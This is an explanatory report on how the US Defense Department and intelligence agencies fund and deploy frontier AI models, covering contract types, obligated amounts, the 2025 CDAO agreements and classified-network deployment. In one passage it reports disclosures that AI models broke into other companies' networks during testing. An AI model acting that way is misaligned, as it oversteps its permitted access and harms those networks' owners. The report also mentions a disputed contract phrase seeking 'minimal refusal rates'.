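# Defense and intelligence funding of frontier AI developers

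## Who buys, who sells and how defense money moves

The US Defense Department and US intelligence agencies buy access to the most capable AI models from the private companies that train them. The trade is new. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, banned military use outright until January 2024. By August 2026 the department was offering a version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, an internal website for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Announcements of these deals mention hundreds of millions of dollars, but the companies can receive far less, depending on who signs the contract and what kind it is.

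### The companies and the agencies

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Four American developers matter most here: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Gemini was the first to join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal, in December 2025. ChatGPT and Grok followed on August 31, 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Claude never joined because of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over permitted uses.

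The main buyer is the Defense Department, or Pentagon. President Trump rebranded it the Department of War by executive order in 2025, though only Congress can change the legal name. Its most important office for this subject is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the department created in 2022 by merging AI efforts that the Secretary of Defense's staff already ran. In June 2025 CDAO signed an agreement with OpenAI, and by mid-July it had announced agreements with all four developers, each worth up to $200 million. CDAO (2025) called its approach "commercial-first", which in practice means using what industry already sells before building its own.

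Several defense organizations besides CDAO work with frontier AI. The Air Force Research Laboratory was working with OpenAI before the CDAO agreement. The Army runs a workspace for language models that other parts of the department also use. US Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for computer network operations, signed its own small agreement with OpenAI in October 2025. DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, instead funds research that may or may not lead to a product.

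There are also 18 intelligence agencies. The Central Intelligence Agency is separate from the Pentagon, but the National Security Agency (intercepted communications), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (satellite imagery) and the Defense Intelligence Agency are part of it, so "defense money" and "intelligence money" overlap. Much intelligence spending is secret, so any total drawn from public contracts will miss some of it.

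### Four routes to a developer

The simplest route is a direct contract, in which an agency pays a developer for work. For the 2025 deals, CDAO used a "prototype other transaction agreement", a contract to build and test a trial version of a system. The appeal, according to Calibre Defence's *Defence AI*, is that it binds both sides legally but avoids some of the regulations on traditional contracts. That suits a software company without a department of procurement lawyers.

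A civilian agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), can also negotiate purchases for the whole federal government. In August 2025 it announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches for $1 (GSA, 2025). In September 2026 it announced a deal with OpenAI for discounted prices that depend on how much agencies use. Under a deal like the $1 offer, a developer can gain a very large number of government users but almost no revenue.

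Resale is harder to follow. The Pentagon pays a cloud company or a software contractor, which supplies the developer's model as part of its own product. In late 2024 Anthropic said it would reach defense and intelligence agencies through Amazon and the data-analysis contractor Palantir, according to Newsio (2025). Microsoft resells OpenAI's tools. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses in intelligence and combat work, contains models from several developers.

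Suppose the Pentagon pays Palantir for Maven, and Palantir pays the model's developer under private terms, perhaps by the amount of text the model processes. A reader of the Pentagon's contract can see Palantir's total but can't work out the developer's share. That share can also move to another developer without making the news. In September 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Palantir kept its customer, and any money Anthropic had been earning from Maven presumably went to the developers of the replacement models.

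The third route is research money, which an agency such as DARPA provides through a grant, a research contract or a prize for solving a stated problem. OpenAI told Army Technology in early 2024 that it was already working with DARPA on tools to secure open-source software, the freely shared code that much infrastructure runs on. A developer can work with DARPA without being paid by it, for example by lending its models to a competition whose prize goes to someone else.

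An agency could also invest in a company by buying its shares or lending it money. Unlike a seller, the company would owe no particular service in return and could spend the money on growth. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, which President Biden signed in October 2024, directs the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and three civilian departments to use their existing powers to "make public investments" in strategic AI technologies and to encourage private investment. The order specifies no companies or amounts.

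### Ceiling, obligation and spending

Three numbers can describe the same contract. The ceiling is the most the government may pay under it. An obligation is money the government has legally committed to pay. Spending is what it has paid.

A hypothetical developer, Northlight, signs a prototype agreement with a ceiling of $100 million. The Pentagon obligates $5 million at signing. Northlight builds a trial system and bills $4 million for it in the first year. The Pentagon likes the result and obligates another $15 million, but then loses interest and closes the project after paying $10 million more.

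| Moment (millions of dollars) | Ceiling | Obligated so far | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| End of first year | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| Second commitment | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| Project closes | 100 | 20 | 14 |

Newspapers reported a $100 million contract, but Northlight received $14 million, without any wrongdoing. The $100 million was a ceiling, and the Pentagon committed only $20 million of it. The Pentagon never owed the other $80 million, and it can release the $6 million that it committed but did not need.

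The real figures can be more lopsided than that. When CDAO announced OpenAI's $200 million agreement in June 2025, it obligated $1,999,998, or about one percent. Breaking Defense wrote in *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) that the deal stood in "stark contrast" to the Pentagon's usual big technology contracts, which spread a very large total over many years and guarantee only a small part of it. That comparison relied on the planned finish date of July 2026, and it now looks weaker. According to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a database of federal contracts, by the end of March 2026 the end date had moved to June 2027 and the recorded value had risen by one dollar.

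The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet sued to obtain, describes later amendments that added to the work. One, dated February 27, 2026, covers OpenAI's move onto classified networks. Either those amendments added very little new money, or the public database does not include it. The second seems more likely, but public records are not enough to confirm it.

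Cyber Command's one-year agreement for "AI platform training" had a ceiling of $3.5 million, and HigherGov lists the whole amount as obligated from the start. On the public record, it committed more money to OpenAI than the better-known $200 million deal.

### How the developers came to accept military work

None of this could have happened under the rules that OpenAI and Google once set for themselves.

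Google's rules came out of employee protests in 2018 against the company's part in Project Maven, the Pentagon program that led to the present Maven system. Google said it would not renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then published a list of uses that the company would not pursue. According to Data Center Dynamics, the list covered weapons, other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that breaks international norms.

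OpenAI's written ban was broader. Its usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and, separately, "military and warfare". On January 10, 2024, the company rewrote the page and removed the second phrase. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) first reported the change. The new policy still banned using the service to develop or use weapons. OpenAI said that some national security work, such as the DARPA project, fitted its mission, and that the old wording had left it unclear whether such work was allowed.

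Critics doubted that the ban on weapons would restrict much military work. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the new wording allowed support for military operations as long as it didn't involve developing weapons in the narrow sense. She called it disingenuous to treat a weapon as separate from the command systems around it. The 2025 agreement supports her view to a fair extent. It covers "warfighting" as well as office work, yet an OpenAI official told Breaking Defense at the time that the ban on weapons still applied. Both can be true only if much of warfighting doesn't count as using weapons.

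Anthropic's national security work also began in this period. In July 2025, the company's head of public sector said its first federal deployments had been in national security and had started more than a year earlier.

On February 4, 2025, Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance (Fortune, 2025). In *Responsible AI*, Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited geopolitical competition as part of the background and argued that democracies should lead in AI. The company replaced its list of forbidden uses with a test of whether the benefits of a piece of work substantially outweigh its risks.

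The government changed its own policy between the two reversals. Biden's October 2024 memorandum starts from the observation that the recent leap in AI had happened mostly outside government. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance", and much of the rest covers how agencies should acquire and use such systems. The Pentagon and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies had 30 days to form a working group on buying AI. Within 210 days, the group had to recommend ways to speed up purchases and to let companies without experienced contracting teams compete. Agencies planning new computing facilities had to consider building them to run frontier models. Biden also ordered a framework that would prohibit some uses of AI and require extra checks on high-impact ones.

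President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum in June 2026. The White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors, and to make sure that no company can switch off or alter a system the military depends on. The privacy group EPIC objects that the new memorandum has no equivalent to the old framework of prohibitions and checks. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the administration complained that Biden's version had fostered dependence on single vendors. But Biden's version called for a competitive market and "a wide range of AI systems". The Pentagon did nonetheless rely on one model, according to Michael. Both presidents set out to obtain frontier AI mainly from the companies that make it.

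### Additionality and steering

If the Pentagon pays a developer $14 million, the company might do more AI work than it otherwise could, or it might only change which work it does. Economists call the first effect additionality, which is how much a payment increases the total resources for frontier AI beyond what would have been there anyway. These resources are money, skilled people and compute (the chips, data centers and power that train and run models). The second effect, steering, changes what existing resources are used for without increasing their total, and one payment can have both effects.

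Additionality can be put as a ratio:

additionality = (resources with the payment − resources without it) ÷ payment

In the Northlight example, if investors were ready to fund everything the company wanted to do, the Pentagon's $14 million replaces their money and the ratio is 0. If Northlight had no other source of funding and puts the full $14 million into AI work, the ratio is 1. If the contract also leads an investor to add $28 million that would otherwise have gone outside AI, the ratio is 42 ÷ 14, or 3. But if Northlight spends $12 million of the Pentagon's payment on engineers and computing to serve the Pentagon, only $2 million is left for training its next model.

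Nobody can observe what a developer would have done without government money, so researchers have to look for indirect evidence of additionality. Such evidence includes a payment that is large relative to the developer's whole budget, or a developer's failure to raise money elsewhere. A data center, chip order or research team that a company can show it would not have paid for without the government is stronger evidence. Money that arrives before private investors take an interest is also more likely to add something than money that arrives after the model is finished. Contract ceilings prove very little, for the reasons above, and a $1 subscription adds nothing directly.

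A gain for one company may also not be a gain for AI developers as a whole. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary argues that what governments and enterprises buy over the next three years will determine which firms operate at scale. That may well be right, but it would not show that these purchases add to developers' total revenue if the money would otherwise have gone to a rival developer.

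Evidence that defense funding steers a developer's work would include engineers moved from commercial products to military ones, a model whose refusals or training the developer altered for soldiers, or a research plan that changed after a Pentagon briefing. The amount of money matters less. Statements of intent are easy to find, but they are weaker evidence than a changed model or a reassigned team. CDAO wrote in 2025 that its agreements would increase the companies' ability to "understand and address critical national security needs", and The Intercept obtained contract language about refining frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

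Google's 2025 principles include a test that helps tell the cases apart, although the company wrote it for another purpose. When Google weighs a piece of work, it asks whether the work needs "bespoke research and development" or relies on general-purpose technology that is widely available. A sailor who uses ChatGPT to fill in a travel form is using it as office workers everywhere do, and OpenAI would have built the product regardless. If defense money steers a developer, the effect should appear in bespoke work, because someone there has to stop doing something else to do it.

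## What the Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements buy

The four agreements that CDAO signed in mid-2025 are the obvious place to look for bespoke work because each commits a developer to build something for the Pentagon. For more than a year, the public knew them mainly from press releases. In September 2026, The Intercept published its account of the contract papers. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that works mainly on catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology, helped with the lawsuit over the papers and posted them on its website. The Intercept had separately sued OpenAI, one of the companies, in 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. That is no reason to doubt the contract language, which the government released, but the commentary on it comes mostly from critics.

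Judging by the contract papers, CDAO was paying largely for the developers' talent, meaning their engineers' time and their knowledge of what their next models might do. Access to the models does little to explain the agreements, because Pentagon staff could already use commercial models through the Army's workspace and through data platforms such as Maven. CDAO pointed this out when it announced the last three agreements on July 14, 2025, and emphasized the companies' "technology and talent".

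### Legal form

The Department of Defense's daily contract list, *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), describes OpenAI's award as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement". "Fixed amount" normally means that the government pays set sums for agreed pieces of work, whatever they cost the company. The Pentagon may use an other transaction agreement for a prototype on several grounds, one of which is that a company from outside the traditional defense industry does a significant part of the work. HigherGov lists that ground for OpenAI and for the other three developers, Google (*HQ08832590013*), Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*) and xAI (*HQ08832590015*).

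For a developer, the form of the agreement may be worth more than the first payment. If an agency chose the builder of a prototype competitively and the prototype succeeds, the agency can award a production contract without a new competition. For example, the same day's list includes a Navy award of up to $96 million to the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton to install wireless networks for civilian mariners, made without rival bids under the exception for work that follows a prototype. HigherGov lists all four frontier agreements as competed but doesn't give the number of applicants.

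Each of the four AI developers has its own agreement, with its own number, value and funding. CDAO can therefore expand one and abandon another, and paying Google more doesn't reduce what OpenAI could earn. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) instead reported that the four would compete for task orders, meaning individual jobs under a shared contract. The Pentagon does buy some things that way. In the June 16 list, five small builders compete for every job under a single $25 million Army construction deal.

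### What the companies agreed to build

The prototypes are supposed to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", according to papers The Intercept obtained. That description could cover almost any military use of AI. The applications include logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting".

CDAO was more specific about the technique: it wanted "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of only answering a question. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* compares an ordinary chatbot, which can plan a vacation, with an agent that can also book it on the user's credit card. In a military version, a supply officer might need a pump for a truck. The agent would search the stock records of nearby bases, draft the transfer order and send it to the officer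 for approval. Building such an agent requires work that a chatbot subscription doesn't include, such as connecting the model to those records, deciding which steps it may take alone and testing what happens when a record is wrong.

The companies described the work in different ways, and OpenAI stressed administration. insideHPC's *OpenAI Wins $200M Contract Targeting Defense Department Efficiency* (2025) quotes OpenAI's plans to improve health care for service members and their families, examine data on purchasing programs and support "proactive cyber defense". When it announced its government business the same day, OpenAI (2025) spoke of helping public servants "cut down on the red tape and paperwork". The Pentagon's notice of the same award also covers warfighting, which was harder to defend to OpenAI's ordinary customers than the work OpenAI described.

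*Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) reported that Anthropic planned prototypes that used the Pentagon's own data. According to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*, Anthropic's staff would work with defense teams to fine-tune the results. Fine-tuning usually means training a finished model further on a narrower set of material. Google offered its cloud, its AI chips and software for building agents. xAI offered Grok 4, its leading model at the time, and tools for particular missions.

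The same agreement can produce both an office assistant and a model refined for national security, and the published figures don't separate the funding for each. Breaking Defense read the awards as a bet on "widely available, widely applicable commercial tech" instead of bespoke military research. That describes the starting point accurately, since all four companies began with models they had built for general use, but it fits the later work less well. Fine-tuning on Pentagon data is bespoke, and by early 2026 OpenAI's deliverables to the Pentagon included "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models".

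CDAO justified the awards on grounds of speed and experience. The Pentagon had already spent almost 18 months studying generative AI through Task Force Lima. By July 2025 CDAO's chief, Doug Matty, wanted to accelerate the use of advanced AI in military missions, intelligence and business systems, which he tied to keeping an advantage over adversaries. CDAO issued the awards under its own authority and presented them as proof that defense purchasing could keep pace with the technology. Google's Jim Kelly gave a similar reason in a company blog post that Washington Technology quoted, writing that the work would spread agentic AI and "drive innovation and efficiency".

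### Information in both directions

All four agreements contain an information-sharing provision. The developers give CDAO access to their best language models, brief it on how well the models perform and forecast how the technology will develop. They also comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI and teach it about the technology. Google, for instance, agreed to lead seminars on "responsible AI" and to brief the Pentagon on how US adversaries use AI. Some of these meetings are classified.

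In return, the developers may receive briefings on military missions and threats, the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, and benchmark datasets for defense uses. A benchmark dataset is a collection of tasks with known answers, which a developer can use to score a model. For example, the Pentagon might assemble 1,000 old reports of helicopter faults, each with the cause that mechanics eventually found. The developer would run its model on the reports and count how often it names the right cause. It could then run the same test on its next model and investigate if the score fell, say from 81 percent to 74.

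Sharing a benchmark therefore lets the Pentagon influence a developer at little expense, because it turns a vague military need into a number that engineers can try to raise. The contract language openly allows this influence, since the briefings are meant to "inform development / release of technologies". However, permission to share a dataset doesn't prove that a company received one or changed a model as a result.

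Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and military conflict at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the papers appeared to be the first to spell out how closely the developers and the Pentagon work together. In her reading, the companies' engineers are "working in lockstep" with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Her claim of close collaboration is well supported. Under the provisions, the Pentagon explains a problem, the developer refines its model, both sides look at the results and the developer refines it again. There is less evidence that the systems are for killing. The released language mentions intelligence analysis and autonomous systems, both of which can contribute to an attack, but the government blacked out the descriptions of later work that could show what the companies built.

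Goodfriend also sees a contradiction between the companies' "firm red lines" on autonomous weapons and their agreement to work on "autonomous systems". The second term is broader and covers both software that reorders truck parts and a drone that picks its own target. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons. Goodfriend's suspicion is reasonable given such a broad contract term, but the term alone isn't enough to show that a company crossed its own line.

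The exchange has since grown beyond the original agreements. OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that the Pentagon planned a working group of frontier developers, cloud companies and its own policy and operational staff to discuss new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. OpenAI said it would take part.

### Tabletop exercises and risk forecasts

The developers' engineers and policy experts also agreed to run tabletop exercises with the Pentagon, in which an organizer describes a crisis and the participants talk through what they would do. For example, the organizer might announce that an AI agent has started sending fuel to the wrong port and that a network failure has cut off the developer's support line. The officers would then have to decide whether to switch the agent off. The engineers can explain what might have gone wrong, and they learn how a military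 headquarters behaves when their product fails.

A related provision covers "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict dangers their own products might pose. According to the contracts, frontier developers have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of upcoming models. The stated purpose is to help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce the risks from those models.

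Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to nearly all of this, mainly because of the conflict of interest. A company that forecasts the risks of its own product has reasons to play down those that might hurt sales and play up those that make the product seem indispensable, such as an arms race with China. She told The Intercept that the forecasts so far have contained little evidence and favored speculative dangers, including threats to human existence. She also pointed to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing, and asked whether such companies are fit to help design safeguards. She would rely on independent assessments instead.

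The conflict of interest extends beyond risk, because under the information-sharing provision the same companies advise CDAO on its strategy for adopting the products they sell. The Pentagon's own checks offer little reassurance. When DefenseScoop asked in 2025 whether and how CDAO had vetted the four developers' models before making the awards, it didn't get a full answer.

Khlaaf's other points are less convincing. The break-ins show that the companies failed to contain their models, but they also make it harder to dismiss warnings about uncontrolled AI as science fiction. And outsiders learned of these incidents from the companies' own disclosures. A developer knows things about an unreleased model that no outsider can learn without its cooperation, so the Pentagon should ask. It would be sensible to take the developer's forecast and then give independent testers enough access to check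 it. The published contract language provides for the forecasts, but it is unclear whether the contracts provide for such a check, because the government withheld the oversight section of OpenAI's later agreement.

### Later modifications and redactions

After the agreements were signed, new versions added deliverables, which are the things a company must hand over. The government blacked out the descriptions of these additions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

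OpenAI's papers provide the most detail. On February 6, 2026, the company and the government signed an expanded version of the agreement, which the Pentagon labeled P00003. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported on a text with that label, which includes the "Mission Models" deliverable and a phrase about "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the text was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. The government's lawyer confirmed that the text was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and several days after that said it wasn't the final version. The government had not produced the final version by the time The Intercept published.

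If the Pentagon released one draft by mistake, it could have released others. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. The provisions that appear in all four companies' agreements, such as information sharing and risk forecasting, are therefore a safer basis for conclusions than a clause that appears in one version of one agreement.

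Three weeks later, on February 27, OpenAI signed an update that extended the work to classified networks and allowed it to place engineers with military units. The update keeps the "Mission Models" heading, but the government blacked out everything beneath it, along with all of a section called "System Oversight". The Intercept found no such section in the papers for Google or xAI. That is weak evidence that those two companies work with less oversight, because the government had not yet released the agreements that put their models on classified networks. The Intercept may therefore have been comparing OpenAI's 2026 terms with papers that cover only the earlier work. Anthropic refused to sign an equivalent update, in a dispute over permitted uses.

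Newer deals are even harder to examine. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for AI on classified systems. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, complained that the Pentagon had given "virtually no details" about the terms. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar quoted in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), argues that contracts, more than laws or regulations, are increasingly setting the limits on military AI. If she is right, a blacked-out oversight section may conceal part of the policy on military AI, whereas secrecy in an ordinary purchase mostly hides prices and technical specifications.

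### What OpenAI has received

The Pentagon obligated about $2 million of OpenAI's $200 million agreement at signing. The rest depends on options, which let the Pentagon add work later without promising to do so. Breaking Defense noted in July 2025 that the four agreements would reach their combined $800 million only if CDAO used every option.

| Developer | Name on the agreement | Start | Recorded end date | Obligated | Record last changed |
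|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | June 16, 2025 | June 15, 2027 | $1,999,999 | March 31, 2026 |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | July 15, 2025 | July 14, 2027 | $1,999,998 | August 15, 2025 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | July 15, 2025 | July 14, 2027 | $1,999,998 | August 15, 2025 |
| xAI | AIQ Phase LLC | July 15, 2025 | July 14, 2027 | $1,999,998 | August 15, 2025 |

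These entries from HigherGov add up to $7,999,993, or one percent of the $800 million. Anyone who searches for xAI by name could miss its agreement. OpenAI's award began as a one-year project and was later extended by a year. HigherGov lists two-year terms for the other three companies, so the extension may only have brought OpenAI's term into line with theirs.

A small first commitment doesn't mean that the Pentagon had doubts about OpenAI, since other contracts on the same day's list also committed little or no money. The Air Force gave Borsight a contract worth up to $2.18 billion to replace the electronics in training aircraft, and obligated about $8.8 million, or 0.4 percent. The Navy signed a $467 million deal for aircraft research and testing and obligated nothing.

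The amount the Pentagon has paid OpenAI under the agreement is not public. One reason, the journalist Jack Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, is that USASpending, the government's main public website for tracking its spending, doesn't have to include other transaction agreements. Another federal database does cover them, but in early 2026 the government began sending its visitors to a site that requires an account. Poulson describes the $3.5 million from Cyber Command as OpenAI's largest public payout, but that figure too is the amount obligated, not the amount paid. He also reports that a security researcher inserted fake $1 subcontracts for OpenAI into official records to show how easy it was.

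The public total looks too small for the work. If one engineer costs OpenAI $500,000 a year in pay, benefits and equipment, which is probably low for a frontier developer, $2 million covers four engineers for a year, with nothing left for computing. OpenAI would have to use that money to build prototypes, run exercises, write forecasts, brief officials and, from February 2026, support classified networks. Slow record-keeping doesn't easily explain the gap, since HigherGov's entry changed on March 31, more than a month after the classified update. The Pentagon may be paying for the newer work through another contract or a secret budget, or OpenAI may be doing some of it at a loss.

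A company could have good reasons to accept a loss. Both OpenAI and xAI used the awards to launch government businesses, and a successful prototype can lead to a production contract without further competition. The information-sharing provision is also valuable because a developer that hears the Pentagon's plans for AI adoption can start building for them before the Pentagon asks for bids.

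## How commercial models reach classified networks

Intelligence analysts cannot use a prototype that runs on OpenAI's servers to work with files stored on a network that has no internet connection. Someone has to install a copy of the model inside that network and get security officials to approve it. Cloud companies and software contractors do much of this work and receive part of the funding.

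### Impact Levels and accreditation

The Pentagon sorts cloud systems by Impact Level (IL), based on how sensitive the data they are allowed to hold is. The lower levels cover public and mildly sensitive information. The best-known deployments of frontier models are at the top three levels.

| Level | Data | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| IL5 | Sensitive but unclassified, such as personnel files | Gemini from December 2025, ChatGPT and Grok from August 2026 |
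| IL6 | Up to secret | Claude from late 2024; agreements with eight other companies in May 2026 |
| IL7 | Top secret and other highly restricted data | The same eight agreements |

IL7 is less official than the other impact levels. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes it as a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems.

Before a system goes live, an official has to accept the remaining security risk by signing an "authority to operate". The paperwork is so heavy that contractors sell AI tools to help with it. Nicolas Chaillan, who founded one such contractor, Ask Sage, called this kind of approval a "compliance nightmare" in an interview with German (2026) for *These startups are racing to make AI safe*.

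An Impact Level describes the system a model runs on. Approval at IL6 means that the system can hold information classified up to Secret, but it doesn't show that the model's answers are right.

### From a commercial server to an isolated one

A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, plus the software that runs it. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Engineers can copy the file from a drive onto an isolated network or send it through a link that passes data only inward. They don't have to repeat the training, but the network needs enough AI chips to run the model.

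A model's weights can be copied into a classified network without being given to the government, if the cloud company guards the file and users can only send questions and receive answers. Claude presumably reached the Pentagon this way, since an Anthropic official told DefenseScoop that the company does not share its raw weights. In the same article, *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led one of the offices that became CDAO, said that sharing them would be "a big deal" because the government could then do much more than use the model.

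The model then needs a host. For Claude, Amazon Web Services (AWS) supplied the cloud and Palantir the software platform, according to German. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's networking, is responsible for GenAI.mil's host environment. A former defense official described the process as "arduous" in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The agency has to find computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask. The National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

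An AI assistant for analysts must also use classified documents without permanently retaining them. If engineers trained a model on every file an intelligence agency holds, anyone with access could try to extract the names of informants in countries they weren't authorized to ask about. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model draws on documents from a separate library. German gives the example of an Iraq analyst who asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. Her system searches a library of reports that matches her clearance and passes the relevant ones to the model, which writes the answer. Many such systems then erase the exchange. If she asks about Chinese weapons, she gets no classified information, because neither her library nor the model's training data contains classified documents on China.

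An isolated copy also doesn't change after installation. When the developer releases a better version, engineers must bring in the new weights and reviewers must approve them. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir who called installing a different model "simple". It also quotes Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who said that software changes at the department can be "excruciating" and that even Microsoft Office takes months to install. The two accounts are compatible because the source was describing the installation and Kahn was describing the bureaucracy around it.

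### Who collects the money

Each stage can pay a different company.

| Stage | Who does the work | Who earns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | AWS, Microsoft, Google or Oracle | The cloud company |
| Preparing secret documents for search | Specialists such as Unstructured | The specialist |
| Security review | Government agencies | Nobody directly; companies bear their own compliance costs |
| Monitoring for errors | Specialists such as Arize AI | The specialist |
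| The screen that users see | Palantir, Ask Sage or the Pentagon itself | The contractor, if there is one |
| Answering questions | The model | The developer, often through a cloud company or contractor |

Google is unusual because it can collect both the developer's share and the host's. Anthropic has to split the money with Amazon or Palantir, on terms that are not public.

The developer's share of a contract could be small. In a hypothetical case, the Pentagon pays a contractor $20 million a year for a classified analysis system. Its 5,000 users each ask 20 questions a day on 250 working days, which makes 25 million questions a year. If the model costs 10 cents per question, the contractor spends $2.5 million on it, or an eighth of the contract price. If the cloud company keeps a fifth of that, the developer receives $2 million. Longer documents or agents that work for an hour at a time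 would raise the developer's share, perhaps by a lot.

Chaillan told German that the business of making AI usable with government secrets was "probably a $2 billion market". He has sold into that market for years, so his figure may be too high. Even a tenth of it would be 25 times the $8 million that the Pentagon publicly obligated under its four 2025 agreements with frontier developers. Ask Sage, one of the intermediaries, had 14,000 subscribing teams across 27 agencies and sold for $250 million in November 2025.

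### Palantir, Amazon and Maven

Intelligence agencies had frontier models on isolated systems before most of the Pentagon did. In May 2024 Microsoft disclosed that it had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 on a top-secret cloud for the agencies, after about 18 months of work. The next month, Anthropic began offering two Claude models through Amazon's marketplace for intelligence agencies.

Anthropic's partnership with Palantir and Amazon followed in November 2024. It made Claude the first model on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Claude was not the first across the whole government, given Microsoft's earlier work. Anthropic still led within the Pentagon in February 2026, when a defense official conceded to Axios that rival developers were "just behind" in specialized government uses.

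Claude's best-known deployment was in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which gathers intelligence from many sources for commanders and analysts to search and use in planning. Kahn told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent. It ran on top of existing software and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. That separation is a real limit, but AI can still influence how weapons are used. Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026) lists targeting among troops' uses of AI, alongside planning and logistics. If an officer picks a target after reading a model's summary, an error in the summary can matter as much as an error in a weapon's software.

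Maven's switch away from Claude was part of a wider move. Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models by September 10, 2026, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. According to Vincent, he also said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Michael isn't neutral, because he had led the department's side of the dispute with Anthropic. In May, Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters that they were reluctant to give up Claude because they thought it was superior. Both accounts may have been right at the time, since OpenAI released better models in between.

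### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon staff encounter frontier AI on GenAI.mil, where they use it for unclassified work. CDAO led the project, and an Air Force division at Hanscom Air Force Base helped build the site. According to Lane's *Hanscom-based Cyber and Networks division key to AI innovation*, users need a common access card, which is the department's standard identity card, and a connection to its unclassified network. A green banner reminds them what they may share. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov that they didn't want to use the site's models for combat. OpenAI added that ChatGPT is poorly suited to combat because it needs a connection and a lot of computing power.

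Michael said the department had 80,000 AI users in December 2025 (DefenseScoop, 2026). GenAI.mil passed one million users within two months of launch, and by then five of the six military branches had made it their main AI platform (DefenseScoop, *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*). Michael said it had reached 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). By early July it had almost 1.7 million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), more than half of the people eligible.

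Some users were following orders. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had written to the whole workforce that he expected every member to "log in, learn it" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). The user count includes anyone who has tried the site, so the volume of work is more informative. In May 2026, CDO Magazine (2026) reported 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users, along with 6.9 million uploaded documents and 870,000 sessions with AI agents. That is about 44 prompts per person since December, or roughly two a week, which is light use for an office worker. At the 10 cents per question assumed earlier, all 57 million prompts would have cost $5.7 million.

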